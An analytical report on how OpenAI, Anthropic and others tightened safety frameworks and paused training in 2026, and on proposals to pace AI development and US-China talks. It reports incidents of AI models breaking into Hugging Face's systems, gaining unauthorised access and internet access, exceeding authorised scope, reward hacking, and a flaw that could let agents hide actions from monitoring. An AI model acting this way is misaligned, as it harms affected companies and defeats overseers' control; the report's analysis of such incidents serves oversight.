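In April 2025 The Decoder noted reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. OpenAI's new framework, published that month, gives some evidence that speed was a concern. The company wrote that it was releasing models more often and needed automated tests that suited "a faster cadence", with experts periodically carrying out deeper checks to confirm the results.

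Software can run thousands of tests overnight, so a shorter review isn't necessarily worse. But automated tests measure only what someone has thought to test, and an expert with several weeks may notice a danger nobody expected. OpenAI attributed the faster schedule to new methods that improve models with less training, and did not mention competition. Those methods made more frequent releases possible, but they don't explain OpenAI's decision to speed up.

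Anthropic's 2024 review also found that in some tests its staff had not used basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as having it reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. This was more serious than lateness because such tests can make a dangerous model look safe. Anthropic alone assessed the risk, which it judged to be low, and it said it was now tracking such gaps. It deserves credit for publishing the mistake.

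In November 2026 California sued OpenAI. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleged that 80 incidents showed a "loss of control" and blamed a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. This is the most direct accusation so far that commercial pressure made a frontier developer careless, but no court has ruled on it yet.

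### Stricter rules under the same competition

In August 2026 OpenAI began rewriting its Preparedness Framework again, this time to make it stricter. One of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face's systems during testing, and another, Astra, seemed close to the Critical level for hacking. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI described the new measures as part of a wider tightening, not only a response to the breach.

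OpenAI's new monitoring uses about 20 percent extra compute, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. It is designed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, OpenAI argued that developers should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Ideally, this would be a safety case, a detailed, evidence-based argument of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power.

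By November OpenAI required an approved safety case for every research job that runs AI agents. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes the system that enforces this rule. The software that runs the models checks each job's ID before producing any output. If a monitoring system stops a job, its output ends within 35 seconds. All jobs stop if the control system itself fails. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*), OpenAI accepts that safety cases slow down its releases.

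Astra was also the first real test of OpenAI's promise to halt. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI promised to stop developing any model at the Critical level until it had specified suitable safeguards, and it expected to update the framework before it had such a model. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level, and it paused much of its work on the model. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level and described stronger safeguards for its release. OpenAI therefore broadly kept its promise, but it was still working out the new standard when it needed to apply it. The safety announcements it posted between 7 October and 9 November did not include a rewritten framework.

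Anthropic became stricter in practice than its policy required. On 30 November, nine months after the company had given up its promise to pause, Amodei announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the pause had led to "costly delays". Anthropic had floated its shares less than two weeks before the announcement, so investors were watching. The pause is good evidence that competition had not made restraint impossible, but the company had no obligation to pause and could end the delay whenever it wanted.

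Google DeepMind also extended its framework in April 2026, adding a category called "tracked capability levels" in some areas of risk, according to an update to Google DeepMind (2025). It had already been applying some safety measures before its models reached the levels it considers critical.

Laws and politics explain part of this. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on how its practices meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. In November it presented its agreements with outside assessors as a way to honour an accord that AI companies had signed at the White House. The breach at Hugging Face probably mattered more to OpenAI's changes, because it showed that a model could harm another company before its release. A company has reason to prevent such accidents even when its rivals are moving fast, since it can be blamed and sued for the damage.

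### Can competition raise standards?

Amodei thinks competition can lead companies to adopt more responsible practices, and calls this a "race to the top". In his November essay he describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice. He writes that once a few candidates say this, the other companies almost always become more interested in the practice. The mechanism is plausible because many of the researchers these companies want to hire care about safety, but his evidence is his own experience of recruiting.

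In a better-documented example, OpenAI writes in a footnote to its framework that two of its internal safety reports parallel those in Anthropic's policy. GovAI counted 11 other companies with similar frameworks, which also fits Amodei's account, although governments were encouraging developers to adopt such frameworks.

OpenAI raised its standards for outside evaluation by copying a commitment from Anthropic, but by less than its chief executive, Altman, had promised. After Anthropic promised in September to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees, Altman promised to do the same. OpenAI signed agreements in November with Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce. Apollo will have a team of six inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information but not findings that are merely unfavourable.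 OpenAI is giving the evaluators access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use". In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) welcomes the programme but points out that this is less access than Altman had promised.

Competition for staff and reputation best encourages safety practices that outsiders can see and rivals can copy without falling behind, such as publishing a report or admitting an assessor. But a company that keeps a promise to stop developing a model while others continue may lose its place at the frontier. This may explain why Anthropic has become more open while its commitments have become less binding.

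Anthropic's case for dropping its pledge to pause depends on how much influence a company loses by falling behind. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, cites an Anthropic comment that "you can't do safety from second place". Yet in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz reads Amodei as accepting that a company can still raise the industry's standards from second place. If Amodei is right, Anthropic could have kept its pledge and lost less influence than it feared.

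## Why did leading companies slow down in 2026, and how did governments respond?

In February 2026, Anthropic gave up its promise to pause. Later that year, Anthropic and OpenAI each stopped parts of their work without any assurance that the other would do the same, so restraint is evidently possible despite competition. But the training pauses lasted only days or weeks, and for anything longer both companies wanted their rivals and governments to act with them.

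### What stopped, and for how long

After its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It restored this work task by task as it added safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had never before paused development over safety concerns.

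Anthropic paused some work after incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company stopped outside hacking evaluations of unreleased models and, for several weeks, the riskier parts of those models' reinforcement learning.

OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. This pause covered reinforcement learning and the company's internal use of its frontier models. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before resuming, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

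| What stopped | Stated trigger | Length | What has resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on models meant for release (disclosed 18 August) | Hugging Face breach; signs that Astra might be at the Critical level for hacking | Two weeks | Ended as planned |
| OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | The same | Until 28 August | Resumed |
| Anthropic: outside hacking tests of unreleased models | Unauthorised access to real systems | Not stated | Resumed by 31 August |
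| Anthropic: higher-risk reinforcement learning | The same | Several weeks | Mostly resumed by 31 August |
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models (September) | A model gained limited internet access | 11 days | Resumed 1 October |
| OpenAI: public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests | Not stated | No new date reported |

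OpenAI's *Path to Astra* gives the date the largest run restarted, and ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* gives the length of the September pause. The Wall Street Journal reported the shelved release, and Reuters carried that report in September.

Neither company came close to stopping altogether. The commentary *Anthropic has some alignment problems* notes that Anthropic released Fable 5.1, and OpenAI was about to release Astra, just as the August pauses became public. Both models had probably finished training some time before. A pause in training affects the next model, so customers may notice nothing for months, which makes a short pause easier to bear commercially.

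### Caution or damage control?

OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It also had little reason to expect its closest rival, Anthropic, to slow down. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that four days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report. Anthropic had probably already stopped some of its riskier training by then, but it did not disclose this until the end of August.

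Both companies disclosed their pauses late, so each must have paused for its own reasons rather than to persuade the other to slow down.

Damage is the obvious reason for the slowdown, since the training pauses all followed security incidents. By October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. California didn't sue the company until November, so the lawsuit cannot have caused the earlier pauses, but OpenAI's lawyers could have anticipated such claims.

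OpenAI also risked losing more staff. Its head of safety systems and its head of ethics had both recently left, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that even more researchers would have left without a pause. If Freedman is right, competition for researchers gave OpenAI a reason to be cautious despite the pressure to move quickly to win customers.

Some of Anthropic's actions are harder to explain by public incidents, because they came months before the incidents it reported in July became public. In February it discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview because the model had started earning rewards without doing the tasks properly. In April it froze all changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged problems in more than a tenth of those environments. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy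 work, and its product teams paused work on most new features.

These measures also had a commercial benefit, since cheating makes a model a worse product and theft does serious harm to the company that owns it. Anthropic's November pause on general releases is better evidence of restraint because it delayed sales.

Damage therefore best explains the timing of the pauses, though a company that cared only about speed would have tried to repair its systems without stopping so much work. It is harder to judge whether the companies stopped for long enough, because they decided for themselves when to resume. Three weeks after OpenAI restarted training, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research said that in a pilot review earlier in the year they had found several weaknesses in its internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all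 the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

### From pausing alone to pacing together

Anthropic distinguishes two ways of pacing AI development. A company can put safety ahead of speed in its own decisions, or the whole field can set up processes that prevent a race to the bottom. Anthropic wrote that it had done the first and that the second would require coordination between industry and government. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told reporters that it was important to start building tools for coordinating pacing "across labs and across countries".

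In July, more than 1,300 people working at frontier companies had already signed a letter calling on the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress. Some of Anthropic's senior leaders also signed. The request was directed at the government and commits the signatories' employers to very little, but it is unusual for so many people in an industry to ask for a way to slow their own work.

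On 12 September, Dario Amodei turned the idea into a plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026), where he gave two reasons why he had changed his mind about how much prudence AI requires. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. The second was the Hugging Face breach, which showed him what a group of misaligned agents would do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over computers across the whole internet.

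He proposes three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Outside evaluators get continuing, employee-like access to each frontier company. They check whether it keeps its commitments, report incidents and help to assess how it trains its models.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

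Anthropic committed only to the first step, which it can take alone. That step would also make the other two easier, because nobody can rely on a promise to slow down without a way to check it. The second step needs the government's help, since some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Amodei is presumably referring to antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors.

Amodei writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, described it similarly in August, saying companies should give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, which need not mean a fixed delay.

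He had thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because the models of that period could barely act on their own or deceive anyone, so researchers would have had little dangerous behaviour to study. He now thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, but the training pauses of 2026 were all much shorter than a year.

### How much time does the American lead allow?

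Amodei thinks companies in democracies can slow down only as much as their lead over China allows. If they slow down more than that, he expects projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party to overtake them. In a passage quoted in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), he warns that those projects would take the alignment risks that American companies are trying to prevent. Even if the projects avoided those risks, he adds, they could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones.

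This limit could be tight. Suppose American companies are seven months ahead and spend a year advancing at half their usual speed, while Chinese developers maintain theirs. The Americans make six months' progress and the Chinese make twelve, so the lead shrinks to one month. Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down* that Amodei believes tighter chip controls and better protection of models against theft could widen the lead over the next three to five years.

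The example assumes that Chinese developers would keep their speed. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (3 December) disputes this, comparing them to a cyclist riding in the leader's slipstream. They distil American models, adopt techniques that American companies have already proved, and buy the same training data a few months later for much less. ChinaTalk estimates that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind without this help. If American companies slowed down, Chinese developers would have less to copy. In the example, if Chinese speed fell to three-quarters of normal, the American lead would still be four months at the end of the year.

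The effect depends on how the companies slow down. ChinaTalk expects limits on compute or on automated AI research to use up part of the American lead, but probably not all of it. If companies instead finished their models as usual and released them six months later, Chinese developers would also have to wait six months for new models to copy, and the gap might hardly change. But a release delay would do little about the danger that alarmed Amodei, because capabilities inside the companies would keep growing at full speed, and the Hugging Face breach happened during testing.

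These estimates are rough, and there is little evidence on how much distillation helps China beyond sources such as DeepSeek's own experiments with R1. Distillation is also becoming harder. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new defences have cut the data available to distillers by 90 to 99 percent, though it expects attackers to find ways round them. If the defences hold, China has already lost much of the benefit of following American companies. The American lead should then grow, but delaying releases would do less to slow China.

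Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, reaches a similar conclusion from compute alone. He puts the American advantage in compute at about nine to one and argues that it will matter more as AI does more of the research, because chips can then do researchers' work as well as run their experiments. He also considers whether China might pool its compute in one project while American companies kept theirs separate, and whether export controls might fail. Their failure would be awkward for the US administration because it has licensed sales of the H200.

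Bauschard makes a more basic objection, that the danger of a Chinese lead is "more asserted than demonstrated", though he accepts that the United States cannot stop developing AI while China continues. He argues that a country with a slightly better model still needs minerals, factories and trained engineers to build drones. If the size of the lead sets the limit on pacing, someone has to decide which lead counts, and a seven-month lead on a general index may matter a lot in a war or not at all. He also accuses Amodei, unfairly, of contradicting himself by fearing that AI may escape human control while assuming that the Chinese state will control its AI. Amodei mentions both dangers and claims only that China would be a threat even if it kept control of its AI.

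### Would pacing protect the leaders?

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, all expressed support for Amodei's proposal, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Altman also promised to admit evaluators. Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, as ETV Bharat reported in September. His reasoning was the opposite of Anthropic's in February, which was that a company could do little alone.

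Some critics suspect that the market leaders want to keep their position. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic was winning that race. The company was preparing to go public and had just reported two consecutive profitable quarters. Karpf does not want the industry to regulate itself. *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, goes further and argues that heavy rules would stifle new companies, while rich incumbents could easily afford them. It also alleges that the evaluators Amodei favours have ties to Anthropic.

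A shared limit on the rate of progress would tend to preserve the existing ranking, and Anthropic was at or near the top of it, so commercial advantage could be a motive for asking everyone to slow down. But that motive does not easily explain why Musk, whose company was further behind, supported the plan. It explains the summer pauses even less well, because a company that stops its own training gives every competitor time to catch up.

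The coming share listings are weak evidence of why companies slowed down, because investors might pay more for a company with a reputation for safety or less for one that delays its products. Anthropic announced its longest-lasting restriction, the pause on general releases, after its shares had begun trading, so the announcement could not have raised the offer price.

Amodei and Karpf disagree less than the title of Karpf's article suggests. In a later passage, which The American Conservative quotes, Amodei writes that "the most effective method of pacing is via regulation" covering every frontier company in the United States. Unlike Karpf, he would let companies coordinate, with government support, until such regulation exists. Karpf is right to worry that this would leave the companies with a great deal of influence over limits that affect everyone. But if the government won't regulate,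 the realistic alternative to coordination is for each company to decide alone how fast to go.

### Two refusals and an accord

President Trump rejected the slowdown within days, arguing that the United States had to keep its lead over China and that "whoever wins AI wins". This would be a strong objection to a long American halt, but Amodei proposed slowing down only until the point where China would catch up. Trump did not explain why a slowdown within that limit would make the United States lose the race.

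Beijing objected for the opposite reason. According to Alberto, Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". The Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, described it as an attempt to hold back China's AI with technological barriers and to exclude the country from global governance. The charge has some basis, since Amodei wants to restrict China's access to chips and have democracies agree on limits before approaching Beijing. He offers China a place in the third step, but by then the United States would ideally have a larger lead, so a Chinese official could reasonably ask what China would gain by waiting.

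Each government thought the proposal would help the other side. They cannot both be right about who would gain on balance, but American companies could lose some of their lead while China also lost access to chips.

On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed an accord at the White House. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, although Trump called it "morally binding". It comes closest to Amodei's first step. An auditor could check whether a company had kept a promise to go slower, but only if the company had first made that promise.

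### The dialogue with China

Four days before the accord, after Trump received Xi in Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China and a channel for the two sides to report AI incidents to each other. China's State Council confirmed both the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts, which are almost identical except that China kept the term "AI". Both governments promised another exchange in November.

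Before leaving for China that month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US and Chinese governments would use the dialogue to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" and to warn each other promptly of serious incidents, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that he expected to advance the dialogue in Shenzhen, where Trump and Xi were due to meet.

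The two leaders discussed AI there on 19 November. News reports of the summit mention no separate session of the dialogue, so the leaders' talks may have been the promised exchange. The reports also mention no agreed method of testing models. The main result was an understanding about weapons. Bessent told CNBC the next day that both leaders agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions".

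The first standard would require a person in every military decision that involves AI, while the second would let armed forces use autonomous weapons in smaller actions. No written statement from the talks included the understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, so no text shows which standard the leaders meant. China's official account is even vaguer. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the state news agency Xinhua reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control". Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

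Both countries also have reasons to interpret it narrowly. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese army wants AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. In September Pete Hegseth had announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the American military's use of AI and drones.

Bessent insisted that the understanding had "nothing to do with competition". He said in an interview that the United States "must stay ahead" in what he called the SI race, and that its best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American companies to remain at the frontier (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*). The Commerce Department had issued its rule on chips in foreign data centres only three days before the summit (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The Trump administration evidently thinks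 it can compete and cooperate with China at the same time, as the United States and the Soviet Union did on nuclear weapons.

Trump sounded a little more open after the summit than he had in September. He spoke of "joint guardrails" and said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", as long as these did not destroy "trillions of dollars of value". But he repeated that whoever wins will win, and neither government announced any such regulations.

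Kumari describes how Amodei had ranked possible agreements with China by difficulty. The easiest would ban particular dangerous uses of AI. Harder ones would have both countries test models for acute risks, create a global standards body, or limit how fast AI may improve itself. The hardest would be a broad limit on the pace of development, because each side would have an enormous incentive to cheat. The Shenzhen understanding is of the easiest kind, but even for this the two governments have not said how either could check that the other was complying.
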